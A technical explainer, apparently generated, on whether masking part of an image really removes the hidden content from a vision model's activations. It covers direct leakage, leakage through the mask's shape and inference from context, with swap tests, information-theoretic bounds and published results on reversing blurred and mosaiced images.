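# Checking that masking an input removes the hidden content from a model's activations

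## What masking should remove and what counts as removed

Masking, in machine learning, means withholding part of an input from a model. Researchers black out a region of an image, or delete some of the patches the model divides it into, and observe how the model behaves without that part. Debugging tools mask regions to find which ones drive a prediction, privacy tools mask faces and account numbers, and experimenters mask an object to get a picture that lacks it. These uses all assume that content a person can no longer see is also unavailable to the model. That is hard to achieve with images. A word can be deleted from a sentence without being replaced, as Jain, Salman and colleagues point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), but an image is a full grid, and most models need something in place of the removed pixels.

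Suppose someone covers the only traffic sign in a street photograph and gives the photograph to an image model. The target property is the fact that the masking should remove, in this case whether the sign was a stop sign. The hidden content is the original pixels under the cover. Whether the masking worked depends on what the model can still compute about the target property, so checking it requires some understanding of how the model processes images.

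### From pixels to activations

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each usually three numbers for red, green and blue. The Vision Transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts the grid into square patches. An image of H by W pixels gives N = HW/P² patches of side P, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of side 16. The model multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix and adds a vector that marks the patch's position. The result is a token, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in that version, and each layer does two things:

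z′ₗ = MSA(LN(zₗ₋₁)) + zₗ₋₁

zₗ = MLP(LN(z′ₗ)) + z′ₗ

Here zₗ₋₁ is all the tokens entering layer l. MSA is self-attention, which lets every token take in numbers from every other token. MLP is a small network that works on each token separately, and LN rescales the numbers. The activations are the values of z at each layer, about 151,000 numbers per layer for the 196 patches and one extra summary token.

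Newer models often use more patches and then merge them. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the vision encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A hypothetical sign 50 pixels wide would usually straddle two or four of these squares, and each of those tokens would also cover some of the surrounding wall or sky.

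After a few layers, the tokens have exchanged information. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to models that combine images and text, describes the finished tokens as holding both local detail and global structure. The timing of the masking therefore matters. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, distinguish replacing pixels before the model processes the image from selecting tokens afterwards. If someone discards the sign's tokens only after the model has processed the whole photograph, the remaining tokens could have picked up information about the sign at every layer.

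Their experiment shows the same mixing by covering an object's surroundings. They read out only the tokens lying on the object, and compared the full image with one in which grey covered everything else. Across ten models, the accuracy of finding a matching object fell to between 28% and 67% of its full-image value, though the object's own pixels had not changed. Some of that loss comes from the grey, which the models blended into the object's tokens, so the figures do not measure lost context alone. They do show that a token's location is a poor guide to what it contains. The one convolutional network, which has no self-attention and builds its representation of the image from small overlapping windows, kept only 66% of its full-image accuracy.

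### The masked input as a formula

The mask M records, for every pixel p, whether it is hidden (1) or visible (0). Whatever goes into the hidden region is the fill, F. If x is the original photograph, the masked one is

x̃(p) = x(p) where M(p) = 0, and x̃(p) = F(p) where M(p) = 1.

Write V for the visible content and E for anything else the model receives, such as a text prompt. The masked input and the activations A are then

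x̃ = g(V, M, F) and A = f(x̃, E).

The hidden content appears in neither formula, but it can come back through the fill F. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) lists several fills in use, including black, the average colour, random noise and content painted in by a generative model. Jain and colleagues also list a blurred copy of the region, which depends on the hidden pixels. A blurred stop sign, for example, is still a red patch with a pale band across the middle.

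With transformers, one can also drop the tokens of the hidden region and put nothing in their place. This removes F from the formula but not M, because the remaining tokens still carry their positions, which reveal the gap. The gap is also coarser than the object, because it consists of whole tokens. *SpurLens* (2025) uses this method on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, whose tokens each cover 28 by 28 pixels, and drops every token that the object's outline touches.

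### Three claims

"The sign was removed" can mean at least three things.

1. The hidden pixels no longer influence the activations. Put different content under the mask, leave the rest alone, and every activation stays the same.
2. The mask adds no information about the target property. Someone who knew only which pixels were hidden would be no wiser about whether the sign was a stop sign.
3. Nobody can predict the target property from the activations, by any method, better than from the base rate. In statistical terms the two are independent.

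A failure of claim 1 is direct leakage, and a failure of claim 2 is mask leakage. If both claims hold but claim 3 fails, the usual reason is context inference, which means that the visible parts of the scene predict what was covered. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) aims for an output that depends on neither the masked-out portion nor the mask itself, two goals close to claims 1 and 2. It does not require claim 3, because its purpose is to explain predictions, which does not need that claim.

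Suppose the person covering the sign traces its edge exactly and paints the inside black before the model receives the photograph. Claim 1 holds, because the model would have received the same grid of numbers if the painted area had contained a yield sign or a photograph of a cat. Claim 2 fails badly, at least in the United States, because a black octagon by the roadside identifies a stop sign as well as the word STOP does. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the federal sign manual, reserves the octagon for stop signs and allows them no other shape.

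Real masks can be nearly as revealing. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier for the ten-category image set CIFAR-10 on masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. Their masks came from methods that pick out the pixels most important to a classification, so the class could influence the shape of the mask. A hand-drawn box should leak much less. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when the inputs determine the class without noise, the choice of which single feature to leave visible can be enough to encode the class.

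If the octagon is replaced with a square box, the same size for every sign and placed without regard to the sign's type, Claim 2 holds, or comes close. Claim 3 can still fail, because the photograph may show a white line across the lane and a junction behind it. *CueCAn* (Gupta, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for missing road signs that relies on such cues. In the paper's video collection from Asian roads, 40% of the signs had a visible cue in the scene, such as a bend or a gap in the median. The best classifier detected whether a frame held such a cue with an F-score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 95.5 out of 100, on data that included frames with the sign painted out. The classifier detects only whether a cue is present, not which sign is missing, so this is evidence that the surroundings carry information, and weaker evidence that they single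 out one sign among many.

The surrounding pixels can also reveal the hidden ones directly, with no knowledge of roads. A thin strip over the signpost hides little, since the colours on either side continue across it. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026) argues that what simple continuation can recover depends on the hidden region's depth (the size of the largest square that fits inside it) rather than its area.

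Claim 1 can also fail while claim 2 holds. A fill that matches the average brightness of the covered region depends on the hidden pixels, which breaks claim 1, but that brightness may be unrelated to whether the sign was a stop sign.

Claim 3 is the hardest to establish because it covers every possible method of prediction. Linear guardedness, a weaker standard from work on erasing concepts, requires only that no affine predictor (a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant) beats a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) stresses that linear guardedness does not imply independence, and that nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept. A nonlinear predictor can also fail while the information is still present. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) traces earlier failures of this kind mainly to predictors that were hard to train.

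### Measuring what is left

Information theory puts claims 2 and 3 on a common scale. The entropy of the target property Y is the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks at anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible answers and the unit is the bit. If half of the signs in a collection are stop signs, H(Y) is 1 bit. If a tenth are, it is 0.47 bits, since "no" is already a good guess. The mutual information between some evidence X and the target is the drop in that uncertainty once X is known:

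I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The mutual information I(X; Y) is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Claim 2 is therefore I(M; Y) = 0, and claim 3 is I(A; Y) = 0.

Here is a worked case, with illustrative numbers throughout. Half of the signs are stop signs. An outlining tool produces an octagonal mask for 90% of the stop signs and, through sloppy tracing, for 10% of the others. After a look at the mask, the uncertainty is that of a 90–10 bet, 0.47 bits, so the mask carries 0.53 bits. A painted stop line is visible in 80% of the photographs with a stop sign and 20% of the rest. Alone, it carries 0.28 bits. If the tracing errors and the stop lines occur independently within each group, the two clues together carry 0.64 bits, less than their sum, because they partly repeat each other. The general rule is

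I(V, M; Y) = I(M; Y) + I(V; Y|M).

The first term on the right is the information the mask gives by itself, here 0.53 bits, and the second is what the visible content adds for someone who already knows the mask, here 0.11 bits. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) conditions on the mask in the same way, to separate class information in the pixel values from class information in the mask's shape. The split can mislead when a clue depends on both the mask and the visible content. For example, a box's size in pixels may mean nothing until the visible signpost shows the distance and hence the real size of the sign. The formula counts this clue as visible content, although a fixed-size box would have prevented it.

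In this example a plain box reduces the total from 0.64 bits to 0.28, but the stop line alone still lets a guesser be right 80% of the time. Accuracy can also miss a leak. With the octagonal masks, the best guesser scores 90% with or without the stop line, because the line is never strong enough evidence to change a guess based on the outline. It only makes some guesses more certain and others less. As Rong and colleagues note, mutual information sets upper and lower bounds on the best achievable accuracy but doesn't determine its exact value.

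### Why processing cannot bring the sign back

The data-processing inequality limits what a model can do with a masked photograph. In the form that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give it, for any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

No computation on X can yield more information about Y than X already contains. A neural network is a computation. Once claim 1 holds, the activations are a function of the visible content, the mask and any outside input, plus perhaps some random noise in the fill, so

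I(A; Y) ≤ I(V, M, E; Y).

A model's activations cannot hold more information about the stop sign than those ingredients do, however large the model is. In the worked case with the plain box, the limit is 0.28 bits at every layer. The same reasoning applies to generated fills. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that a generative model asked to fill in a dog's missing snout may paint the snout again. If the generative model never had access to the hidden pixels, it based its guess on the rest of the dog, so the fill adds no information. The fill may still make the answer much easier to extract.

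Input outside the mask should be checked because it can also reveal the hidden content. A prompt such as "How far away is the stop sign?" reveals that there is a stop sign even if the mask covers it completely, and a file name may do the same.

The inequality sets an upper limit on information, and a model may keep far less than that limit. It also counts information regardless of whether anyone can extract it. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with a label as the plain text, although nobody can use it without decrypting it. A network's layers can do something like decryption, so a simple predictor may find the stop sign more easily in a late layer than in the masked pixels. This can happen without direct leakage and doesn't violate the inequality.

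### Which claim each use needs

Measuring how far a model relies on a region requires claims 1 and 2. Jain and colleagues give the example of a dog in its owner's arms. Masking the owner and measuring the change in the output shows how much the prediction depended on a person being there. If the hidden pixels or the outline still reveal the owner, the measured reliance will be too low. Claim 3 should not be required, because the model should be able to use whatever it can infer from the remaining scene. An input that satisfies all three claims can still cause missingness bias, where the odd look of the masked image changes the output. Jain and colleagues found that an image classifier drifted towards answers like "maze" and "crossword puzzle" as they blacked out patches.

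Hiding private content requires claim 3, because an attacker can use any route to recover it. *TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents disclose private details from documents. With fields masked using the correct list of what was private, the share of attacks that failed to extract the value levelled off above 90% and never reached 100%. Some values leaked directly because they ran past the edge of their boxes. Others could be inferred from what was still visible, as when an age and a birth month reveal most of a date of birth. For the street photograph, a strict privacy mask might have to cover the stop line too.

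A control case also needs claim 3, because the feature must be absent from the model's activations. For example, to test whether a model reports a stop sign only when its activations represent one, an experimenter needs photographs that don't produce that representation. Covering the sign may not be enough, because a model that recognises the junction may represent a stop sign anyway. If the model then reported a stop sign, the report would be faithful to its activations even though no sign was visible.

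| Route | What gives the stop sign away | Claim that fails | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct leakage | Hidden pixels that still reach the activations | 1 | Swap test: change the hidden content, keep the mask and visible parts fixed, and compare activations |
| Mask leakage | An octagonal hole, or a telling size or position | 2 | Predict the target property from the masks alone |
| Context inference | A stop line or junction left in view | 3 | Retraining test: train a new model on masked inputs and compare it with prediction from masks alone; a probe then checks the original model's activations |

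## Testing whether hidden pixels can still change the activations

Claim 1, that the hidden pixels no longer influence the activations, is the easiest of the three to check, because an experimenter can change those pixels and see whether the activations change, as the swap test does.

### Running a swap test

For the street photograph, the steps are as follows.

1. Save the mask as a file and use that file in every run. Fix the random seed as well, so that a noise fill or a random crop comes out the same each time.
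2. Make several copies of the photograph that differ only under the mask. One keeps the stop sign, and the others have a yield sign, solid black, solid white and a fine checkerboard in its place.
3. Run each copy through the whole pipeline, from opening the file onwards, with the masking at its usual point.
4. Record the activations at every layer and position. For each layer l and each pair of copies x₁ and x₂, compute Dₗ = max |Aₗ(x₁) − Aₗ(x₂)|, the largest change in any single number.
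5. Run one copy several times without changing anything. The largest difference between these runs is the tolerance for that layer.
6. Turn the masking off and repeat. Dₗ should now be large. If it isn't, the recording is faulty.

The masking passes if no Dₗ exceeds its tolerance. The tolerance allows for graphics processors adding numbers in a different order between runs, which can change the last digits. Software settings that force a fixed order may reduce the tolerance to zero. The maximum is safer than an average because a leak through one token at the edge of the sign would barely change an average over 151,000 numbers.

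The hidden content of the copies should differ as much as possible, since a leak may depend on only one feature of it. For example, if the mask fills the covered region with its average colour, the test would miss the leak when comparing two red signs with the same average, but catch it when comparing a black region with a white one.

Finding where a difference first appears also helps identify its cause. If the numbers entering the model already differ, the fault is in how the image was prepared. If they match exactly and the model has no other access to the photograph, the hidden pixels cannot cause a difference in its activations.

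The mask has to stay the same when the hidden content changes. If an outlining tool drew a new mask for the yield sign, the masked area would become a triangle and the activations would change, but it would be unclear whether the pixels or the outline had changed them. A mask that depends on the content is a case of mask leakage, which needs its own test. The pipeline should still regenerate everything else it derives from the photograph, such as a thumbnail or an automatic caption.

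Passing this test therefore rules out only direct leakage from the hidden pixels. The mask's octagonal outline and the stop line on the road are the same in all five copies, so the model may still represent a stop sign in each one, including the copy with a checkerboard under the mask.

A failure shows that hidden content influences the activations, but not that anyone could identify the sign from them. The size of Dₗ doesn't settle this, because a tiny change may reliably track the type of sign and a large one may reflect only brightness.

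### Fills that only weaken the signal

Blur, mosaic and added noise all make the fill F depend on the hidden pixels, so claim 1 fails by design. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a mosaic replaces each block of pixels with the block's average. How much this dependence matters depends on how much of the hidden content someone can recover.

*Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) showed that whether a human can recognise the result is a poor test of such fills, though people used to rely on it. The researchers trained a neural network on about 60,000 mosaiced photographs of 530 celebrities and tested it on new photographs of the same people. Mosaic windows of 16 by 16 pixels reduced each face to a grid of 14 by 14 grey squares. The network named the right person 57% of the time, compared with 0.19% for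 random guessing and 75% for the same kind of network on clear photographs. The researchers also had YouTube blur the faces of 40 people. They could not identify the blurred faces by eye, but a network identified 58% of them.

More recent attacks recover the picture itself. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) started from random noise and adjusted it until blurring it reproduced the published blurred image. On lightly blurred licence plates, a standard plate reader got 35% of the characters right before this reversal and 88% after it. With a stronger blur, accuracy rose from 26% to 60%. An exact Gaussian blur is reversible in principle, because no two images have the same blurred version. Software rounds the numbers, but enough information survived the rounding for the attack to work. The attack assumed that the attacker knew the exact blurring code and settings.

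The same attack did not help against a mosaic of four by four blocks. The plate reader scored about 25% before and after the attack, close to the 22% it scored when the whole plate was a single block. Averaging discards detail, so many images produce the same mosaic, and the program has no way to identify the original.

A model needs little detail to answer a question that has few possible answers. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a classifier on mosaiced handwritten digits, and it identified 84% of them from a four by four grid. From a single block it identified 22%, about twice the rate of random guessing. A single block records only the average brightness, but that helps because a 1 usually takes less ink than an 8. Average colour could similarly help a model answer "Was it a stop sign?", which has only two possible answers, because the average colour of a stop sign is a shade of red.

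Noise has a similar weakness. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used damaged images to train models to rely on visual input. They covered whole patches instead of adding Gaussian noise, because even high levels of noise typically left the content recognisable. They support this with example pictures, not a measurement.

Recovery can succeed even when no trace of the hidden pixels survives. In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) found 11 of 15 face-anonymisation methods at least partly reversible. They distinguish inversion, which undoes the anonymiser's operation, from reconstruction, which fills gaps using regularities in faces, such as inferring the colour of one eye from the other. Inversion needs a trace of the hidden pixels, but reconstruction can work from the visible part alone, so it may succeed against a masking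 that passes the swap test.

### Masking after pixels have mixed

A solid black fill can leak too, if the masking comes after a step that mixes neighbouring pixels. In an illustrative row of eight pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 255, the first three show a wall of brightness 200, and the mask hides the other five, which show a sign. The sign is dark (40) in one copy of the row and bright (220) in the other. The pipeline halves the row by averaging adjacent pairs of pixels, and it treats an averaged pixel as hidden only if the mask covers more than half of it.

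| Step | Dark sign | Bright sign |
|---|---|---|
| Original row | 200, 200, 200, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 200, 200, 200, 220, 220, 220, 220, 220 |
| Halve, then mask in black | 200, 120, 0, 0 | 200, 210, 0, 0 |
| Mask in black, then halve | 200, 100, 0, 0 | 200, 100, 0, 0 |

The second small pixel is half wall and half sign. If masking comes last, this pixel stays visible, and anyone who assumes the wall continues at 200 can calculate the hidden value exactly: 2 × 120 − 200 = 40. If masking comes first, the two rows are identical.

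A blur can carry the signal into pixels that the sign never touched. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the third pixel, which shows only wall, becomes

¼ × 200 + ½ × 200 + ¼ × h = 150 + h/4,

where h is the first hidden pixel. That gives 160 beside the dark sign and 205 beside the bright one. A mask that fits the sign exactly leaves this pixel visible. Masking before the blur solves the problem, and so does widening the mask by as many pixels as the blur reaches, here one.

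Softening a mask's edges causes a related leak. Mahloujifar and colleagues also attacked a procedure for blurring faces in the ImageNet photograph collection. It blurs the mask as well as the face so that the border looks smooth, which makes pixels near the border a blend of original and fill. With a black fill, the same softening would leave a faint ring of the sign around the hole.

Some steps let hidden pixels affect visible ones much farther away. For example, if a pipeline rescales a photograph by its average brightness before masking, making the hidden sign brighter slightly darkens every visible pixel.

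Lossy compression mixes pixels within blocks. McPherson and colleagues explain that JPEG converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of a wave pattern that covers the whole block. Rounding these coefficients produces small errors throughout the block, so wall pixels that share a block with the sign's edge contain faint ripples that depend on the sign. Many JPEG files also store colour at half resolution, which extends this effect to blocks 16 pixels wide.

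JPEG can also make a swap test pass when it should not. The street photograph was probably already a JPEG before the experiment. If the experimenter pastes a yield sign into that file and then masks the region, the ripples from the original stop sign remain unchanged on the wall in every copy, so the test can't detect them. To measure this spread, the experimenter has to paste the new content into an uncompressed image, save each copy as a JPEG and only then mask it. If only the compressed file exists, it is safest to extend the mask to the edges of the blocks it touches, with a margin beyond them.

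### Masking inside the model

Late masking means removing the sign's tokens, or its positions in the grid, after the model has started to process the full photograph. By then, self-attention may have carried the sign's content into every other token. In a convolutional network, each 3 by 3 convolution spreads a pixel's influence one grid position further in every direction, and each position spans more of the photograph as the network shrinks the grid. Global pooling then averages all positions into one list of numbers, so the sign no longer has a separate position to remove.

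Bradbury and Zhong (2025), in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, measured this spread in the encoder of the image generator Flux. The encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid with one position for every 8 by 8 pixels, and editing software commonly applies its masks to that grid. They changed one pixel slightly and recorded the change at every grid position. In pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, half of the effect fell within about 33 pixels of the altered one on average, and 90% fell within about 129 pixels. The convolutions alone let each grid position draw on a region 217 pixels wide, and an attention layer in the middle of the encoder extends this to the whole image.

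A generator can use such traces. *JUST-DUB-IT* (Chen, Korem and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model to redraw a speaker's lips to match speech in another language. At first, the researchers encoded the original video and replaced the lip tokens with noise. The tokens for the jaw and cheeks still held traces of the lip movements, and the model used them to reproduce the old movements instead of matching the new speech. The researchers then designed the mask with what is in effect a swap test. They encoded each video with and without the lips masked, subtracted one result from the other, and masked all the tokens that the lips had affected. In an encoder like Flux's, where a change may reach every position, this method would need a cut-off, and anything below it would still leak.

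The leak can also come from shrinking the mask to fit the grid. In one example, *When Test-Time Guidance Is Enough* (2026) masks a T-shirt in a video. Simple shrinking let the shirt's old outline into the edited video, and widening the mask prevented this. The problem gets worse as the encoder compresses the picture more strongly.

In vision transformers, the tokens outside an object may hold much information about it. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) compared each finished patch token with the summary token, which the model uses to classify the image, and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside a box drawn around the object. In a standard vision transformer, it did in 42.7% of images, so the closest match was usually in the background. The figure for a ResNet, a common convolutional network, was 68.4%.

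The background tokens ended up closest to the classifier's summary, which could mean that the transformer classifies images by their backgrounds. To test this, Shi and colleagues masked patches in the input image and ran the model again. Accuracy did not fall when they masked the patches most similar to the summary, up to 70% of the image, but it fell sharply when they masked the least similar ones. Since the background pixels were of little use to the classifier, they conclude that information about the object had moved into the background tokens. In a smaller transformer, they restricted attention in every layer to small windows of neighbouring patches. The share of images whose most similar patch lay inside the box around the object rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

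Given these results, late masking looks unsafe. If someone discards the sign's tokens at the last layer, the remaining wall and road tokens may still encode a stop sign. The evidence is indirect, because a background token's similarity to the summary token does not reveal what the background token encodes. Each image also had a single labelled object, and information about a small sign in a busy street may spread less. A swap test on the wall and road tokens alone would measure the effect for a particular model and photograph.

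### Dropping tokens and blocking attention

Dropping the sign's tokens before the first layer avoids both this spread and an unnatural fill, because no layer receives them. Blocking attention to them has nearly the same effect and keeps the number of tokens constant, which many programs require.

Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026), in *Cloak*, used blocking in a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They hid the robot's gripper from the camera on its wrist, so that the model would also work with other grippers and hands. The model cuts each image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14, and its attention layers compute

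Attn(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + A)V.

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which determines how much token i draws from token j. Dividing by √d, where d is the dimension of the vectors being compared, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and V contains the values that these weights combine. Cloak adds A to the scores, where A is −∞ if patch j is masked and 0 otherwise. A score of −∞ becomes a weight of exactly zero, so no token receives anything from a masked patch.

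The block has to apply at every layer, because if it covered only the first, the visible tokens could get information about the gripper in the second. Cloak uses the same A in all self-attention layers of the image encoder and also blocks the masked tokens in the larger model that combines the image with the instruction. Convolutional networks need a similar block at each layer, which a technique called layer masking provides.

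A swap test on such a model will still show differences at the masked positions. Each layer adds its result to the token it received, so a masked token carries its original content through every layer even though it doesn't affect any other token. The experimenter should check the visible positions separately and make sure that no later step uses the masked ones. A final step that averages all the tokens, for example, would reintroduce the hidden content.

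Patches on the mask's edge are a second weak point. Cloak counts a patch as masked only when more than half of its pixels are, so a patch with up to 98 hidden pixels out of 196 stays in use. For a small object, these pixels can be a large share of the hidden content. Suppose a box of 50 by 50 pixels covers the sign, and its top left corner falls seven pixels across and seven pixels down inside a patch. The box covers nine patches completely and the surrounding ones by half or less. Only the nine count as masked, so 736 of the 2,500 hidden pixels, or 29%, are in patches that stay in use. Masking every patch that the box touches would remove these pixels too, but it would also hide some of the visible wall.

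Piseno and colleagues describe this leak and close it during training by pasting a shifted copy of the same image over the gripper, so that edge patches contain ordinary scenery. The shift is at least a third of the image in each direction, so a region narrower or shorter than that cannot receive its own pixels. A region larger than the shift in both directions can, and a gripper close to the camera may well be that large. Cloak uses this fill only during training. When the robot is in use, only a slight widening of the mask protects the edge patches.

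This may hardly matter for Cloak's own purpose. With a five-fingered hand it had not been trained on, the masked model completed an average of 82% of the stages in its tasks, compared with 54% for the same model without masking. A robot can do that well even if some gripper pixels still affect the activations, so the score is not evidence for claim 1.

### Copies outside the mask

Cloak also doesn't mask the images from an external camera that films the same robot. Piseno and colleagues left them unmasked because these images contributed little to the problem of unfamiliar grippers. Masking only the wrist camera's images would therefore not be enough to remove the gripper's appearance from the activations entirely.

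Ordinary photographs can have the same problem. Some vision-language models receive a large picture as several enlarged tiles plus a small copy of the whole. If a program masks the sign in the tiles but makes the small copy from the original file, the model still receives the sign in the small copy. A swap test catches this if the new content goes into the original file. If someone pastes the yield sign only into the tiles, the small copy doesn't change and the test wrongly passes.

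Text that accompanies the picture can also reveal the hidden sign. If software writes a caption from the unmasked photograph, it has to write a new one for each copy, so that a change from "stop sign" to "yield sign" shows up as a difference in the activations. Captions that a person wrote earlier, and place names and keywords stored in the file, stay the same in every run, so the swap test cannot detect what they reveal. The experimenter has to read them and remove any mention of the sign.

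## What the mask's shape and position reveal

A black octagon over the stop sign passes the swap test, but its shape still reveals the sign. How much this matters depends on whether the model can detect the outline. A masking program usually gives the model the masked image but not the mask, so the model has to infer from the image which pixels are covered. This is easy with a flat black octagon but may be impossible with a well-matched fill.

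### How much of the mask gets through

Rong and colleagues derived an identity that separates the information in the mask from the information in the visible pixels. As before, Y is the target property, M the mask and x̃ the masked image. Someone who learns both x̃ and M ends up with the same total information about Y in either order, so

I(M; Y) + I(x̃; Y|M) = I(x̃; Y) + I(M; Y|x̃).

Moving one term across gives

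I(x̃; Y) = I(x̃; Y|M) + I(M; Y) − I(M; Y|x̃).

The left side is the information the masked image contains about the target property. On the right, I(x̃; Y|M) is what the visible values add once the mask is known, and I(M; Y) is the information in the mask alone. The subtracted term, I(M; Y|x̃), is what the mask adds once the masked image is known. If the hole is clearly visible in the image, this term is zero, and the masked image contains all of the mask's information about the target property.

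In their example, the task is to classify whether an object is in the left or right half of the picture. The mask covers the object, so it falls on the same side. To illustrate this in bits, suppose that both sides are equally likely and that the background is the same plain wall in every picture. The mask's position then gives the full 1 bit of information about the class, with none coming from the visible pixels.

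| Fill | Visible values, given the mask | Mask alone | Mask, once the image is known | Masked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Faint seams | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 + 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 |
| Perfect match to the wall | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |

With the grey fill, a classifier can score 100% by checking which side is grey. With the perfect fill, all the masked pictures look the same, so only the mask file shows which side was masked. The middle row shows a hypothetical fill whose seams let a detector pick the correct side 75% of the time.

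Dropping the hidden tokens reveals the mask's shape and position just as the grey fill does, because the positions of the remaining tokens show which ones are missing. A method that prevents direct leakage of the hidden content can therefore still leak whatever can be inferred from the mask.

Rong and colleagues measured both parts of the leak on CIFAR-10, using the average colour as the fill. Their mask-only classifier, a ResNet-18 convolutional network, reached almost 80% accuracy, so the masks alone revealed a lot about the class. To test how much of this information remained in the masked images, they trained a small network to label each pixel as original or filled, and it made almost no mistakes. The subtracted term was therefore close to zero, and the mask's information was available to any classifier trained on these images. Computing the fill from neighbouring pixels and adding a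 little noise made the filled pixels much harder to detect.

The 80% figure does not apply to masks that people draw, because Rong and colleagues made their masks with attribution methods, which score each pixel's importance to a trained classifier. Their masks for CIFAR-10 images also involve 1,024 separate choices, one per pixel, and identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits. A person drawing a box chooses only the positions of its four edges.

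In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell whether the person in a photograph was labelled "female" or "male". They derived the labels from captions in the COCO photograph collection. Full photographs gave an AUC of 93.4%, and white silhouettes of the annotated outlines on a black background gave 74.8%. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random pair of one woman and one man correctly, so 50% is chance. An outline of a person shows hair and clothing, so it may reveal more than the outline of a sign with a standard shape, unless that shape is unique to one type of sign.

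Removing the outline and keeping only the positions of 17 body points gave a score of 64.8%. When the poses were also scaled to the same area and centred, the score was 58.0%. Part of the drop probably reflects the lost size and position, but this test also used a simpler network. A white box in place of the person gave a lower score than the pose did, though the network could still learn a difference from the box's size and location. Replacing outlines with fitted boxes therefore reduces mask leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

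### Masks that a trained model chooses

The leak can be much larger when a model learns which parts to hide. *Have We Learned to Explain?* examines systems that train two networks together. A selector takes the whole input and chooses which features, such as individual pixels, to keep. A predictor receives the kept features, with a marker in place of the others, and predicts the class. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises each kept feature, which is meant to make the selector keep the features that matter.

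The paper's proof that one kept feature can encode the class assumes noise-free classes and at least as many features as classes.

1. The selector has the whole input, so it can work out the class itself.
2. It can use a code that assigns one feature to each class. For an image of a 3, it keeps only the pixel that stands for "3", whatever that pixel's value.
3. The predictor learns the code and reads the class from the position of the kept pixel.
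4. Predictions are then as good as the full input allows, at the cost of one kept feature. Keeping more features adds to the penalty and cannot improve the predictions, so the best solution keeps at most one.

The researchers found the same behaviour in practice. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, a method called L2X kept one pixel per image and classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given every pixel. They then trained a separate evaluator on images in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being hidden. These random masks carry no information about the digit, so the evaluator could learn only from pixel values. Given the single pixels that L2X had kept, it got 11.4% right, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

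The evaluator had almost certainly never received an image with 783 of its 784 pixels hidden, so part of its failure may come from unfamiliar input. The conclusion doesn't depend on that failure, because the brightness of one pixel could hardly be enough to tell ten digits apart with 96% accuracy. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under the same kind of evaluator.

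Training a new classifier on the selected pixels would not expose the code, because that classifier would learn it too. This is one way mask leakage can distort rankings of attribution methods.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turned the problem into formal definitions. Write x_V for the visible values and x_H for the hidden ones. A selector has no label leakage if

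p(Y | x_V) = p(Y | x_V, M),

and no feature leakage if

p(x_H | x_V) = p(x_H | x_V, M).

The left side of each equation gives the probabilities implied by the visible values alone. The right side adds the fact that this selector showed these values and hid the rest. If that fact changes the probabilities, the selector's choice carries information.

Their worked case has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label that is their sum.

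| First feature | Second feature | Label | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | First feature = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Second feature = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Second feature = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose the predictor receives "first feature = 1". This selector shows the first feature only when both features are 1, so the hidden feature must be 1 and the label must be 2. If the selector had picked the feature at random, the hidden one would be equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label equally likely to be 1 or 2. The selector hides five of the eight values in the table, and the predictor can recover all five.

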